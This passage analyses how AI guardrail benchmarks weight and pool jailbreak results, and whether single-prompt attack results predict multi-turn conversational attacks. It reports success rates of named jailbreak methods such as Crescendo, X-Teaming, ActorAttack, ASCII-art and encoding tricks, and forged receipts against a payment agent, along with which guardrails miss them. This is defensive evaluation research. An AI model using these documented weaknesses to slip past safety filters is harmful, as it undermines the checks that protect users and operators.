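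Two recent papers have measured how much averaging over attacks hides, and the amount varies widely between defences. *INSEP* (2026) proposes a defence against abliteration, a way of editing an open model so that it stops refusing. The paper scores several defences on a composite that averages harm over different attacks, then recalculates the score using only the most harmful attack on each defence. The paper's own method lost 7% of its composite score, while a rival called LAT lost 58%. The top-ranked defence stayed the same, but a different one moved into second place.

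*Blind, Not Weak* (2026) studies defences for models that read both images and text. It compares the average success rate of eleven attacks with the share of harmful requests on which at least one attack worked. That share was 3.3 times the average with no defence, and 6.8 times with the guardrail Qwen3Guard and an add-on that the paper calls an amplifier. At the second ratio, an average success rate of 5% would mean that at least one attack worked on 34% of requests.

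The gap in *Blind, Not Weak* widened as the defences improved. A better defence can lower the average by stopping most attacks almost completely, while a remaining attack still often gets through. Across ten combinations of guardrail and target model, the amplifier reduced the success of nine attacks, left one unchanged and increased the success of CodeAttack.

### Two guardrails and two winners

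A test might run two guardrails with the same false-positive rate on 900 static prompts and 100 adaptive conversations, counting each conversation as one item.

| | Static prompts | Adaptive conversations | Pooled by count | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail A | 95% | 10% | 86.5% | 52.5% |
| Guardrail B | 85% | 70% | 83.5% | 77.5% |

Pooling by count gives A a score of 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 10 = 86.5 and B a score of 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 70 = 83.5, so A scores 3 points higher. With the same detection rates but equal weights, B scores 25 points higher.

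A misses 135 items in total and B misses 165, so A correctly has the higher pooled score. But 90 of A's misses are conversations, compared with 30 of B's. Anyone who attacks A through a conversation will usually succeed, which the pooled score of 86.5% doesn't show.

A leads B by 10 points on prompts and trails by 60 on conversations. If conversations have weight w in the pooled score, the two guardrails tie when 10(1 − w) = 60w, which gives w = 1/7, or about 14%. With 900 prompts, they tie at 150 conversations, and B wins if the tester collects any more than that, while A wins with any fewer. The number collected may depend only on the budget, since a live adaptive conversation costs far more to produce than another filled-in template.

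Weighting every method equally is still arbitrary, because someone has to decide what counts as a method. Suppose the tester divides the 900 static prompts into nine kinds, such as role play, translation and encoding, and treats adaptive conversations as a tenth, so that each kind has a weight of 10%. If A catches 95% of every static kind and B catches 85%, the scores are again 86.5% and 83.5%. When a benchmark counts many closely related static attacks as separate methods, conversations can have little effect on the score even though every method has the same weight.

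The right weights depend on where the guardrail will operate. An online form that accepts one message and keeps no history isn't exposed to multi-turn attacks, so A is the better choice. For a chat assistant, I would choose B without much hesitation.

A similar reversal occurs in real data. The main jailbreak figure in *BELLS-O* weights four datasets equally, although they range from 1,364 to 8,233 attacks. By this measure, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, detects 88.2% of attacks and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash detects 86.9%. When I weight every attack equally instead, using the separate results that Waibl and colleagues publish, I get about 88.5% for gpt-oss-120b and 89.3% for Gemini. The weighting can therefore decide a close ranking, but the difference here is too small to show which model is better, especially since nearly half of the attacks come from BET's ten requests.

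### Inside the BELLS score

The BELLS score comes from Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, the predecessor of *BELLS-O*. They tested commercial and open-source guardrails alongside general chat models that they had simply asked to classify prompts as harmful or benign. The formula is

BELLS = ¼ · D_adv + ¼ · D_direct + ½ · (1 − FPR)

D_adv is the detection rate on harmful requests in jailbreak form, D_direct is the detection rate on plainly worded harmful requests, and FPR is the false-positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts.

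The jailbreaks fall into three types of very different sizes. The test has 3,557 narrative jailbreaks, which wrap a request in a story or role, and 548 syntactic ones, which use tricks such as encoding or reversing the text. The remaining 60 are "generative" prompts, all of them from PAIR. To stop the narrative type from dominating, Mariaccia and colleagues mix item-count weights with equal weights:

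w_i = 0.7 · p_i + 0.3 · ⅓

where p_i is the type's share of the jailbreaks. For PAIR, p is 60 / 4,165, or 1.4%, and the weight comes to 0.110. D_adv makes up a quarter of the total, so PAIR is responsible for about 2.75 points out of 100.

| Component | Test items | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts left alone | 330 | 50.0 |
| Direct harmful requests | 330 | 25.0 |
| Narrative jailbreaks | 3,557 | 17.4 |
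| Syntactic jailbreaks | 548 | 4.8 |
| PAIR prompts | 60 | 2.8 |

The adjustment helps, since PAIR would be worth only about a third of a point without it. But a guardrail that missed every PAIR prompt could still score 97. If the three attack types had equal weights, PAIR would be worth 8.3 points. Mariaccia and colleagues write that the formula represents the attack types fairly, which seems overstated given that PAIR has 11% of the weight in adversarial detection.

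Even 2.75 points can change the ranking when scores are close. Mistral Large, NVIDIA's NeMo and Lakera Guard scored 0.825, 0.820 and 0.810, so different results on 60 prompts could have reordered all three. The gaps between them are also smaller than their published margins of error, which range from 0.034 to 0.075.

BELLS tests only single messages and gives every guardrail the same saved PAIR prompts, so even these 2.75 points come from a static replay rather than a live attack.

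*Metrics Description*, by CeSIA, the French AI safety centre behind the BELLS benchmark, explains that false positives have half of the weight so that a classifier that labels everything as harmful doesn't score well. Such a classifier gets 0.5 under the BELLS formula, but would get 0.67 if the three rates were weighted equally.

A guardrail that never flags anything scores 0.5. If D is the average of the two detection rates and FPR is the false positive rate, the score is ½ + ½(D − FPR), so any guardrail that flags harmful and harmless prompts equally often scores exactly 0.5. A score of 0.700 is therefore only two fifths of the way from 0.5 to a perfect 1, and a reader who takes zero as the starting point will overestimate weak products.

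The formula also fixes the relative weight of false positives and missed attacks. A one-point rise in the false-positive rate cancels a one-point rise in detection on both harmful sets, or a two-point rise on one of them. NeMo's detection rate was 19 points higher than that of the chat model DeepSeek V3 on one harmful set and about 10 points higher on the other. DeepSeek still scored higher, 0.839 to 0.820, because it wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless prompts while NeMo flagged 18.9%. That ranking may well be right for a consumer chatbot. But Mariaccia and colleagues argue that in high-stakes settings a missed attack matters more than an occasional false alarm, and an operator who agrees would need different weights.

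A composite score can hide a very low detection rate. LLM Guard, an open-source filter from Protect AI, scored 0.700 with detection rates of 79.9% and 0.2% and a false-positive rate of 0.0%. The score is ¼ × 0.799 + ¼ × 0.002 + ½ × 1, where the last term, for false positives, contributes 0.500 of the total.

The main results table labels the 0.2% as adversarial detection, but its two detection columns appear to be swapped. A separate table breaks down detection of direct requests by type of harm. Averaged over the eleven types, LLM Guard's rate is 0.6% and Lakera Guard's is 66.5%, exactly the figure that the main table gives as Lakera's adversarial rate. The text also describes LLM Guard as good at detecting some sophisticated jailbreaks. LLM Guard apparently caught about 80% of jailbreaks and almost no plainly worded harmful requests. Both rates have the same weight, so the swap doesn't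 affect the score, but a buyer relying on the main table would conclude that the filter is weak against jailbreaks rather than direct requests.

The 79.9% is itself a pooled figure. A guardrail that caught every narrative and PAIR prompt but missed every syntactic one would score 80.8%. Mariaccia and colleagues report that LLM Guard failed on basic transformations such as Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. They also describe LLM Guard as focused on jailbreaks, so blocking plain harmful requests may not be its main purpose.

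The false-positive rate of 0.0% is also limited, because BELLS measures it only on ordinary harmless prompts. It leaves out harmless requests in jailbreak form, which Mariaccia and colleagues considered ambiguous. A filter that flags prompts for their jailbreak form can therefore raise its detection score without raising its measured false-positive rate. *BELLS-O* does test harmless requests in jailbreak form, and on its in-house jailbreak set, LLM Guard flagged 56.6% of them.

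### Multiplying instead of adding

*CircleGuardBench*, a benchmark from White Circle, which also sells guardrails, combines accuracy and speed in an "integral score". This score is the product of the selected F1 scores, adjusted for moderation errors and running time.

Multiplying test scores instead of averaging them removes the limit on how far one failure can lower the overall score. If a guardrail has F1 scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10 on three tests, the average is 0.67 but the product is 0.09. An F1 of zero on any one test makes the whole score zero. HiveTrace, another vendor, uses harmonic and geometric means for a similar purpose, since they also pull the score toward the weakest result.

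This protection covers only weaknesses that have their own F1 score. If a single F1 covers all jailbreaks, the guardrail can miss every attack from a method that supplies 3% of them, and that factor will barely change. The tester still has to choose how finely to divide the attacks, just as with equal weights.

A product is also hard to interpret without knowing how many factors it contains. A guardrail with an F1 of 0.9 on every test scores 0.81 when two tests are multiplied and 0.59 when five are. Integral scores are comparable only when they are computed from the same set of metrics.

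Speed strongly affects the score. *CircleGuardBench* limits a system with perfect accuracy to 0.7 if it takes longer than the acceptable time. A system at the fast end of the scale with no moderation errors and an F1 of 0.84 on each of two tests would get 0.71 and rank above it. White Circle defends this as a realistic trade-off, since a guardrail that delays every reply may be unusable. That is a fair argument for live chat but a poor one for an operator who screens documents overnight, and that operator cannot remove the penalty from the integral score.

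### Keeping the measures apart

*BELLS-O* does not give an overall composite score for this reason. Waibl and colleagues publish each guardrail's detection rate, false-positive rate, response time and cost side by side, arguing that the right balance depends on the deployment. They cite *CircleGuardBench* as an example of a composite score that hides which product is best for a buyer with a particular time limit.

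Readers of a table like this still need to look at more than one column. Lakera Guard has the highest jailbreak detection rate, 95.3%, but it also flags 81.9% of harmless prompts in the jailbreak tests. GPT-5.2 detects 90.5% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags about 16% of harmless prompts. If false positives made up half the score, as in BELLS, GPT-5.2 would lead Lakera Guard by about 0.87 to 0.57.

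The averages hide a weakness against ASCII art, a technique that draws the letters of a request out of keyboard characters. Across 19 guardrails, the median detection rate for ASCII art was 11.6%, the lowest of any technique, and 17 of the 19 caught less than half. The two exceptions, PIGuard and LLM Guard, caught 90% and 100% of the harmful ASCII-art prompts but also flagged 88% and 100% of the harmless ones. They were reacting to the format, so their detections are of little use to an operator who wants to allow harmless ASCII art.

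GPT-5.2's detection rate on ASCII art equals the median, 11.6%. On the other eight groups of techniques in the same dataset, its rate ranges from 88.8% to 96.5%. Its overall figure of 90.5% is an average over four datasets, and ASCII art makes up about 11% of one of them. ASCII art therefore has a weight of about 2.8% in the overall figure, almost the same as PAIR's weight in the BELLS score. GPT-5.2 misses nearly nine tenths of the ASCII-art prompts, but this lowers its overall figure by only about 2.5 points.

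*BELLS-O* pools its jailbreak results, though it keeps detection separate from cost and speed. A buyer can find the weakness because Waibl and colleagues also publish the breakdown, but the groups in that breakdown are pooled too. "Encoding", for example, includes Base64, leetspeak, Morse code and Braille. GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, caught 29.0% of the encoded prompts, which could mean it recognised some encodings well and missed others entirely.

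A breakdown can only cover attacks that are in the test. *BELLS-O* has no multi-turn attacks, and it excludes prompts that an attacker optimised against a particular target model. It finds that GPT-5.2 detects 90.5% of jailbreaks, but that figure doesn't measure how well the model would detect Crescendo or a live run of TAP. Adding those attacks with a small weight would hardly change the overall figure, so a buyer would need to see the results for them separately.

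### When one number is useful

There is a good practical case for a single score. A buyer has to pick one product, and no product is likely to lead in every column of a table with 19 guardrails and nine groups of techniques. The buyer will weigh the columns somehow, perhaps without noticing. A published formula at least lets other people see the weights and object to them.

A common score also makes it harder for vendors to choose flattering comparisons. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that a fair comparison needs a shared measure. AI companies have tended to describe their safeguards in their own terms and to compare each model with its predecessor. Such a comparison can show that a model has improved, but not whether it is secure or how it compares with a competitor's model.

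Detection rates for small groups of prompts are also noisy. If a guardrail detects half of the 60 PAIR prompts in BELLS, the 95% confidence interval extends about 13 points in each direction. In *BELLS-O*, the rate for each type of harm is based on 100 prompts and can be off by about 9 points. In a table with dozens of such rates, some will look alarming or impressive by chance.

Pooling reduces this noise, but the gain can be misleading. In the example with guardrails A and B, B's detection rate on 100 conversations is 70%, give or take 9 points. Its pooled score of 83.5% is uncertain by only about 2.3 points, because the 900 static prompts make up 90% of the weight. A buyer still knows B's detection rate on conversations only to within 9 points, and would need to test more conversations to narrow that range.

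If the weights in a pooled score match real use, the score estimates the share of all attacks that the guardrail will catch. For example, if 5% of the attacks on a service are multi-turn, the test should give them 5% of the weight. An operator can use that estimate to forecast the number of incidents, as long as attackers don't switch to whichever method works best. I doubt that many benchmarks have weights that match real use, since their item counts usually reflect which prompts were available or easy to generate.

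To be comparable, two scores must also come from the same procedure. Mozilla.ai, which maintains software for running different guardrails through one interface, enforces this automatically. According to its *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, two results are comparable only if they share the same dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and testing software. A vendor's score and a competitor's score from another website will seldom meet these conditions.

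Even within one leaderboard, small gaps between scores may not be statistically significant. HiveTrace's *Methodology* gives this warning about its own ranking and notes that the company publishes neither confidence intervals nor sample sizes. Publishing the number of items in each group would let readers estimate the uncertainty.

The most useful addition to a pooled score is the results behind it. Artificial Analysis leads with average F1 but also reports the share of unsafe content caught and the share of safe content allowed, because the more serious error depends on the product. A report that combines single prompts and adaptive conversations in one score should at least include the detection rate and number of items for each attack method, what counts as one item, the weights and the false-positive rate. A buyer comparing guardrails A and B needs only four detection rates to recompute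 the ranking under any weighting.

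## Whether results on single prompts carry over to conversations

Testing a system with single prompts takes much less work than testing it with live conversations. If systems that resist one kind of attack also resisted the other, a tester could run only the single-prompt test, and combining the two results into one score would lose little information. Researchers have compared resistance to the two kinds of attack in models without guardrails and, less thoroughly, in guardrails.

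### Fifteen models tested both ways

Cisco's report *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, for a total of 30,090. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could adapt to the model's replies, and Cisco counted 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations.

The two attack success rates differ by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the models. The table lists those eight and Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest rate on single prompts. The last column is calculated as explained below.

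| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Difference in points | Pooled by count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 | 28.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 | 6.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 | 3.9% |
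| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 | 29.1% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 | 58.5% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 | 57.1% |

Grok without reasoning and Nova 2 Lite are a tenth of a point apart on single prompts, but in conversations Grok has the highest attack success rate of all 15 models and Nova 2 Lite has the lowest.

Low attack success rates on single prompts are a somewhat better guide to results in conversations. Attacks on each of the five Claude models succeeded between 2.19% and 3.64% of the time on single prompts, and between 11.16% and 16.20% of the time in conversations. But GPT-5.4, which did about as well as the Claude models on single prompts, did clearly worse in conversations, where nearly a quarter of attacks succeeded.

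The same change to a model can also affect single-prompt and conversation results by different amounts. Turning on reasoning lowered the success rate of attacks on Grok by 10 points on single prompts and by 45 points in conversations.

Conley and Chang divide the multi-turn attacks into five families of strategy. Averaged over all models, the attack success rate ranged from 20.04% for Crescendo to 29.89% for role play. Within each family, the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was between 79.51 and 89.25 percentage points. Success therefore depended far more on the model than on the strategy, although even the models with low overall rates did noticeably worse against some strategies than others.

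### Pooling the Cisco results

Conley and Chang report the two rates separately and recommend that developers do the same. Pooling them by item count shows what a single figure would have hidden. The report gives only the total number of multi-turn attacks, but an even split would give each model about 466. The pooled attack success rates for two of the models are then:

- Gemini 3 Pro: (0.1810 × 2,006 + 0.7335 × 466) / 2,472 = 28.5%
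- Nova 2 Lite: (0.3405 × 2,006 + 0.0789 × 466) / 2,472 = 29.1%

Grok with reasoning is at 27.7%. These three models are within 1.5 percentage points of each other, but their success rates in conversations are 73%, 8% and 43%.

Gemini even looks slightly safer than Nova 2 Lite. At the same rates, the two would have tied with about 490 multi-turn attacks per model instead of 466, and Nova 2 Lite would have looked safer with more. Weighting the two tests equally would give Gemini 45.7% and Nova 2 Lite 21.0%. This is the same reversal as with the invented guardrails A and B in the previous section, but with real rates.

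### Limits of the Cisco study

Conley and Chang tested the models without external guardrails, such as the system prompts and content filters that a finished product may have, so the results show how well the models themselves refuse.

The two tests also use different material. Cisco's single prompts rely on templates such as impersonation and paraphrase, and the team deliberately included prompts with high success rates. The multi-turn attacks follow conversational strategies, so the number of turns alone can't explain the difference between the two rates. Amazon's Nova models may do worse on single prompts because several of Cisco's templates work well on them.

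Sampling error is a smaller concern. If the 466 attacks on Gemini were independent, its multi-turn rate would have a margin of error of about ±4 points. The true margin is probably wider, because conversations average almost five attacks each and attacks in the same conversation are likely to succeed or fail together. But it would have to be many times wider to explain a 55-point gap.

Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's testing pipeline without rechecking them. Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits when models appear to need extra protection. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the study, but it doesn't obviously explain why three models did much better in conversations.

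### Guardrails against nine attacks

A guardrail can change which attacks are dangerous, so results for a model without one may not apply once it is added. *SoK*, the survey of guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues, reports attack results for Llama-3-8B with and without a guardrail. Without one, LLM-Fuzzer, which mutates jailbreak templates written by people, succeeded in 49% of attempts and ActorAttack in 22.7%. When the open guardrail WildGuard checked the input, LLM-Fuzzer never succeeded, but ActorAttack still succeeded in 15% of attempts.

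Wang, Ji and colleagues ran nine attacks in all. Seven are single-turn:

- 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet
- GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to a request
- AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm
- TAP
- LLM-Fuzzer
- DrAttack
- MultiJail, here a set of 315 harmful prompts in Bengali

The other two, ActorAttack and X-Teaming, are multi-turn. The table gives the share of attacks that each guardrail flagged. It covers only guardrails that decide from the prompt or from the target model's internal signals. The single-turn column is a plain average over the seven attacks.

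| Guardrail | Seven single-turn attacks | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | 88.3% | 26.0% | 4.0% |
| GradientCuff | 84.8% | 35.2% | 29.0% |
| WildGuard | 79.6% | 24.3% | 2.0% |
| SelfDefend, intent version | 78.4% | 23.3% | 3.0% |
| SelfDefend, direct version | 69.6% | 29.8% | 1.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 51.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GradSafe | 44.2% | 13.7% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard | 37.6% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
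| Perplexity filter | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every guardrail in the table had a lower detection rate on each of the two multi-turn attacks than its average on the single-turn attacks. GuardReasoner, a model that reasons in writing before it classifies a prompt, had the highest detection rate on single prompts but missed 96% of X-Teaming attacks.

A guardrail can be right to let a harmless opening question through, so the attack success rates matter too. GuardReasoner reduced the average success rate of the seven single-turn attacks from 14.2% to 2.1%. Among the multi-turn attacks, it reduced ActorAttack's success rate from 22.7% to 14.3% but did not reduce X-Teaming's, which was 91% without the guardrail and 92% with it.

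In the survey, GuardReasoner has the lowest average attack success rate of any guardrail, at 13.5% over the nine attacks. About three quarters of that average comes from X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack. The average therefore far overstates the risk for an operator who expects few multi-turn attacks, and could dangerously understate it for one who runs a chat assistant.

The results also help separate the effect of multiple turns from the effect of adaptation. ActorAttack used the same saved scripts against every guardrail, while TAP and LLM-Fuzzer adapted during the test. GuardReasoner let through 74% of the ActorAttack scripts, but only 7% of the TAP attacks and 2% of the LLM-Fuzzer attacks. For this guardrail, spreading a request over several messages seems to have mattered more than adapting a single prompt. However, the test included only one static and one adaptive multi-turn attack,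 so the difference could partly reflect how well those particular attacks were written.

### Guardrails that read the conversation

Most guardrails in the table classify one message at a time, which may explain these results. Wang, Ji and colleagues therefore looked separately at three they class as session-level: versions of Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner that check the model's response together with the dialogue history.

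The three classifiers with access to the conversation history did somewhat better against ActorAttack, which succeeded 22.3%, 14.8% and 10.7% of the time. X-Teaming succeeded at least 95% of the time against all three. Access to the history was not enough by itself, perhaps because the developers had trained these classifiers mostly on shorter exchanges.

*Conf-Guard* tested guardrails on conversations in more detail. It had one language model attack another with 13 multi-turn strategies on 10 topics, and replayed human attacks from MHJ to a model that generated new replies. It then set each guardrail's threshold so that the guardrail wrongly stopped 5% of harmless conversations. The table gives the share of malicious conversations in which the user still received at least one harmful response.

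| Guardrail | Automated attacks on GPT-5 | Automated attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 5.8% | 23.6% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 11.1% | 35.1% | 31.4% |
| HarmBench classifier | 18.8% | 9.6% | 47.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, latest exchange only | 22.1% | 22.6% | 40.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, with history | 42.8% | 60.6% | 37.2% |
| *Conf-Guard* | 3.8% | 10.1% | 19.8% |

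Giving Llama Guard 3 the earlier messages made it much worse against the automated attacks and only slightly better against the human ones. So a buyer who asks whether a guardrail reads the whole conversation should also ask for its results on conversations.

Even results on one set of conversations don't always carry over to another. The HarmBench classifier did best against the automated attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and worst against the human attacks. The gap widened when the developers instructed the replying models to comply more readily, which made safety depend more on the guardrail. With those instructions, WildGuard missed 3.8% of the automated attacks on GPT-5 and 62.9% of the human attacks.

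*Conf-Guard* has no single-prompt comparison, so its results can't show how much harder conversations are for the same guardrail. They do show that a guardrail can detect attacks in conversations, since WildGuard missed few of the automated conversations with GPT-5. In the survey, however, WildGuard's response-checking version failed to stop 95% of X-Teaming attacks. The two studies used different attackers and target models, and the guardrails in *Conf-Guard* classified finished conversations, so attackers had no chance to rewrite a blocked message.

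### The same pattern under encryption

*HE-Guardrail* repeats part of the survey's test with encrypted prompts, which the server processes without being able to decrypt them. The encrypted guardrails made the same decision as their ordinary versions in 99.7% of cases, so encryption is unlikely to have affected the results much.

With Llama-3-8B again as the target, Llama Guard 3 reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 11.0% to 7.1%. Almost all of the improvement came from the five single-turn attacks:

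| Attack | Success without a guardrail | Success with Llama Guard 3 | Attacks that passed Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the internet | 14.3% | 9.6% | 33.6% |
| GCG | 13.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| AutoDAN | 2.0% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| DrAttack | 11.0% | 7.0% | 39.0% |
| MultiJail | 9.5% | 7.9% | 37.1% |
| ActorAttack | 16.3% | 16.2% | 98.5% |

The average success rate of the five single-turn attacks fell from 10.0% to 5.3%, while that of ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack, fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

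Llama Guard 3 flagged 1.5% of the ActorAttack sessions and 1.83% of the harmless prompts in the same study. It was therefore no more likely to flag these attacks than to flag harmless prompts, which can't be seen from the average of 7.1%.

*HE-Guardrail* is a useful but not fully independent check on the survey because it follows the survey's choice of attacks and target model. A peculiarity of the ActorAttack scripts would therefore affect both.

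### Defences against a stronger conversational attack

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang et al.) tested three defences against CrescendoX, an attack that writes messages as Crescendo does and uses X-Teaming's methods to revise them and decide when to retry. Two of the defences, Backtranslation and Aligner, alter the text going into or out of the model. The third, NBF, is a conversation guardrail that tracks how the dialogue develops.

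| Target model | No defence | Backtranslation | Aligner | NBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 88.7% | 79.1% | 79.6% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 86.2% | 80.4% | 81.1% |

The undefended rates come from a separate experiment in the same paper, so small differences mean little. With 159 objectives, each rate also has a margin of error of roughly 5 to 6 points. Backtranslation and Aligner may have helped a little on Llama, but none of the defences came close to stopping the attack. NBF's result is the most discouraging, since NBF is designed to catch attacks that develop over a conversation.

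Zhang and colleagues didn't test the same defences against single prompts. Their results show that a strong conversational attack can defeat these defences, but they may also be weak against a strong single-turn attack.

### More turns or more tries

Attacks may succeed more often in conversations than in single prompts simply because a conversation gives the attacker more chances to get a harmful reply. The title of a 2025 paper, *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem*, reflects this scepticism. If this view is right, testers could get much the same information by sending more single prompts.

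*AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% for attacks over five turns and 35% for single-turn attacks, and attributes the improvement to the conversations being adaptive and iterative. But five independent single-turn attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once in 88% of cases (1 − 0.65⁵), so repetition could in principle account for the whole difference.

Extra tries probably don't account for all of the multi-turn attacker's advantage in *AutoAdv*, because repeated tries at the same objective are rarely independent, as PAIR's runs showed. Settling this would require giving the single-turn attacker five tries and counting the successes.

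*David vs. Goliath* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. It used reinforcement learning to train one AI agent to jailbreak another. One version of the attacker could send up to three messages, while the other could send only one but had a larger token budget. On the hardest tasks, the success rate peaked at 77.4% for the multi-turn attacker and 73.1% for the single-turn one. Both learned to write short prompts of about 70 tokens, which suggests neither relied on building up elaborate context.

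This is good evidence that the extra turns added little in that setting. But three turns is a short conversation, and attacking an agent's use of tools may take less preparation than getting a chatbot to write something harmful.

Whether single-prompt results carry over to conversations also depends heavily on the target model. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran single-turn and multi-turn attacks on three open models, using three sets of harmful objectives. The table averages the success rates over those sets, counting one run per objective.

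| Attack | Type | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Single-turn | 29.8% | 26.4% | 4.2% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Single-turn | 71.2% | 47.5% | 3.9% |
| Crescendo | Multi-turn | 55.8% | 21.7% | 8.5% |
| ActorAttack | Multi-turn | 37.3% | 37.0% | 35.4% |

AutoDAN-Turbo beat both conversational attacks on Qwen and Llama. On gpt-oss-20b it almost never worked, while ActorAttack did about as well as it had on the other models. A few extra tries would not close that gap, because an attack with a 4% success rate would need about eleven independent runs to have a 35% chance of succeeding at least once. Testing gpt-oss-20b only with these single-turn attacks would make it look far safer than it is.

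Averaged over all three models, the single-turn attack AutoDAN-Turbo has a higher success rate (40.9%) than the multi-turn attack ActorAttack (36.6%), but this average does not show the one model on which multi-turn attacks matter most.

*MultiBreak* (2026) also finds that conversations succeed more often than single prompts. It compares multi-turn attacks with single-turn attacks that an automated method wrote for the same harmful requests. Matching the requests removes one weakness of Cisco's comparison, but the result still depends on how good the single-turn method was, and AutoDAN-Turbo's results show how much that can matter.

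An older comparison provides weaker evidence. *M2S* (2025) cites success rates above 70% for human conversations against defences that held automated single-turn attacks to single-digit success rates. The comparison involves more than the number of turns, since it also sets skilled people against automated attackers.

### How much of the conversation an attack needs

Another way to study the question is to remove messages from a successful attack and see whether it still works. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) did this with conversations produced by X-Teaming and by TROJail, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. They deleted messages from the beginning, sent the remaining ones to the target in a new chat, and let it write new replies.

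Suppose the original conversation reached a harmfulness score v at turn j. Replaying only the last k of the attacker's messages gives a new score ṽ_k. The effective horizon is the smallest k for which

ṽ_k ≥ v − ε

where ε is a small allowed drop in the score. Dividing the effective horizon by j gives the share of the attacker's messages that the attack still needed.

In two-turn attacks, the average share of messages needed for the attack to work was 0.73 with X-Teaming and 0.68 with TROJail. Each two-turn attack needs either one message (0.5) or both (1), so these averages mean that about 54% of the X-Teaming attacks and 64% of the TROJail attacks worked with the last message alone. Once the attacker had found them, the attacks that needed only the last message were effectively single prompts. In a larger test with five-turn X-Teaming attacks, the average share was 0.51, or between two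 and three messages.

These figures may understate how much context the attacks need. Each shortened conversation is another attempt with newly generated replies, so some may have succeeded by luck. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the deleted messages may also have helped the attacker work out what to ask next.

He and colleagues removed one earlier exchange at a time and asked the target to answer the final message again. In successful attacks, 52.9% of the exchanges were unnecessary by this test, while removing any one of the other 47.1% made the final answer safe. Chance has the opposite effect here, since it can make an irrelevant exchange look necessary if the new answer happens to be safe. The estimate is still about half in both studies.

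Extra history can hinder an attack. Wei and colleagues took X-Teaming attacks that had failed after five turns and gave them five more. Continuing the full conversation raised the overall success rate by 8.8 points on average across six target models. Going back to the most successful turn and keeping only the messages needed to reproduce it raised the rate by 17.4 points, although finding those messages takes additional queries.

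In *APort Vault* (2026), Uchibeke used 4,371 attempts by contestants competing for prize money to get an AI payment agent to send money to someone it shouldn't pay. Uchibeke replayed the attempts on 14 models, once with only the attacker's last message and once with the attacker's full sequence of messages. The attempts could be scored without a judge model by checking whether the forbidden payment went through.

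Replaying the full sequence of turns greatly helped one kind of attack but did not help most others. At the level where the agent could pay three approved recipients, the multi-turn replays produced 113 forbidden payments, and 111 of them came from 103 attempts involving forged receipts. Averaged over all attacks, these results would have looked like a general weakness to multi-turn attacks rather than a weakness almost entirely to forged receipts.

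Uchibeke's company developed the payment check that the paper also evaluates, but the comparison between final messages and full conversations doesn't depend on that product. A more important limit is that the contestants wrote their messages for a different live agent, and nobody adapted the replayed messages to the 14 models.

### What extra tries can explain about guardrails

Zhang and colleagues measured how much multi-turn attacks depend on their budgets. They first allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target, then at most 10, with no restarts. On GPT-4o, the success rate of ActorBreaker (formerly ActorAttack) fell from 64.8% to 30.8%, and X-Teaming's fell from 87.9% to 71.7%. Crescendo's rose slightly, from 74.2% to 79.3%. The larger budget therefore explains about half of ActorBreaker's success in that experiment and none of Crescendo's.

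Nearly all of this evidence is about how target models refuse. Repeating a prompt can succeed against a model but, as explained earlier, does little against an input guardrail.

The ActorAttack results are especially informative about guardrails because both the survey and *HE-Guardrail* used fixed scripts, so extra tries can't explain the misses. Every input guardrail in the survey missed at least 64% of the scripts, so the guardrails must have had trouble recognising the attacks from the text they were given.

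X-Teaming is a less clear case because it adapts and retries, so some of its success against guardrails could come from repeated attempts. To measure how much, a tester would have to give an adaptive single-turn attacker the same number of exchanges with the same guardrail. None of these guardrail studies reports this comparison.

### How far one test predicts the other

Guardrails that detect more single-turn attacks also tend to detect more multi-turn attacks. Across the nine guardrails in the survey table, the rank correlation between single-turn detection and average detection of the two multi-turn attacks is about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The three or four weakest guardrails on single prompts were also the weakest in conversations.

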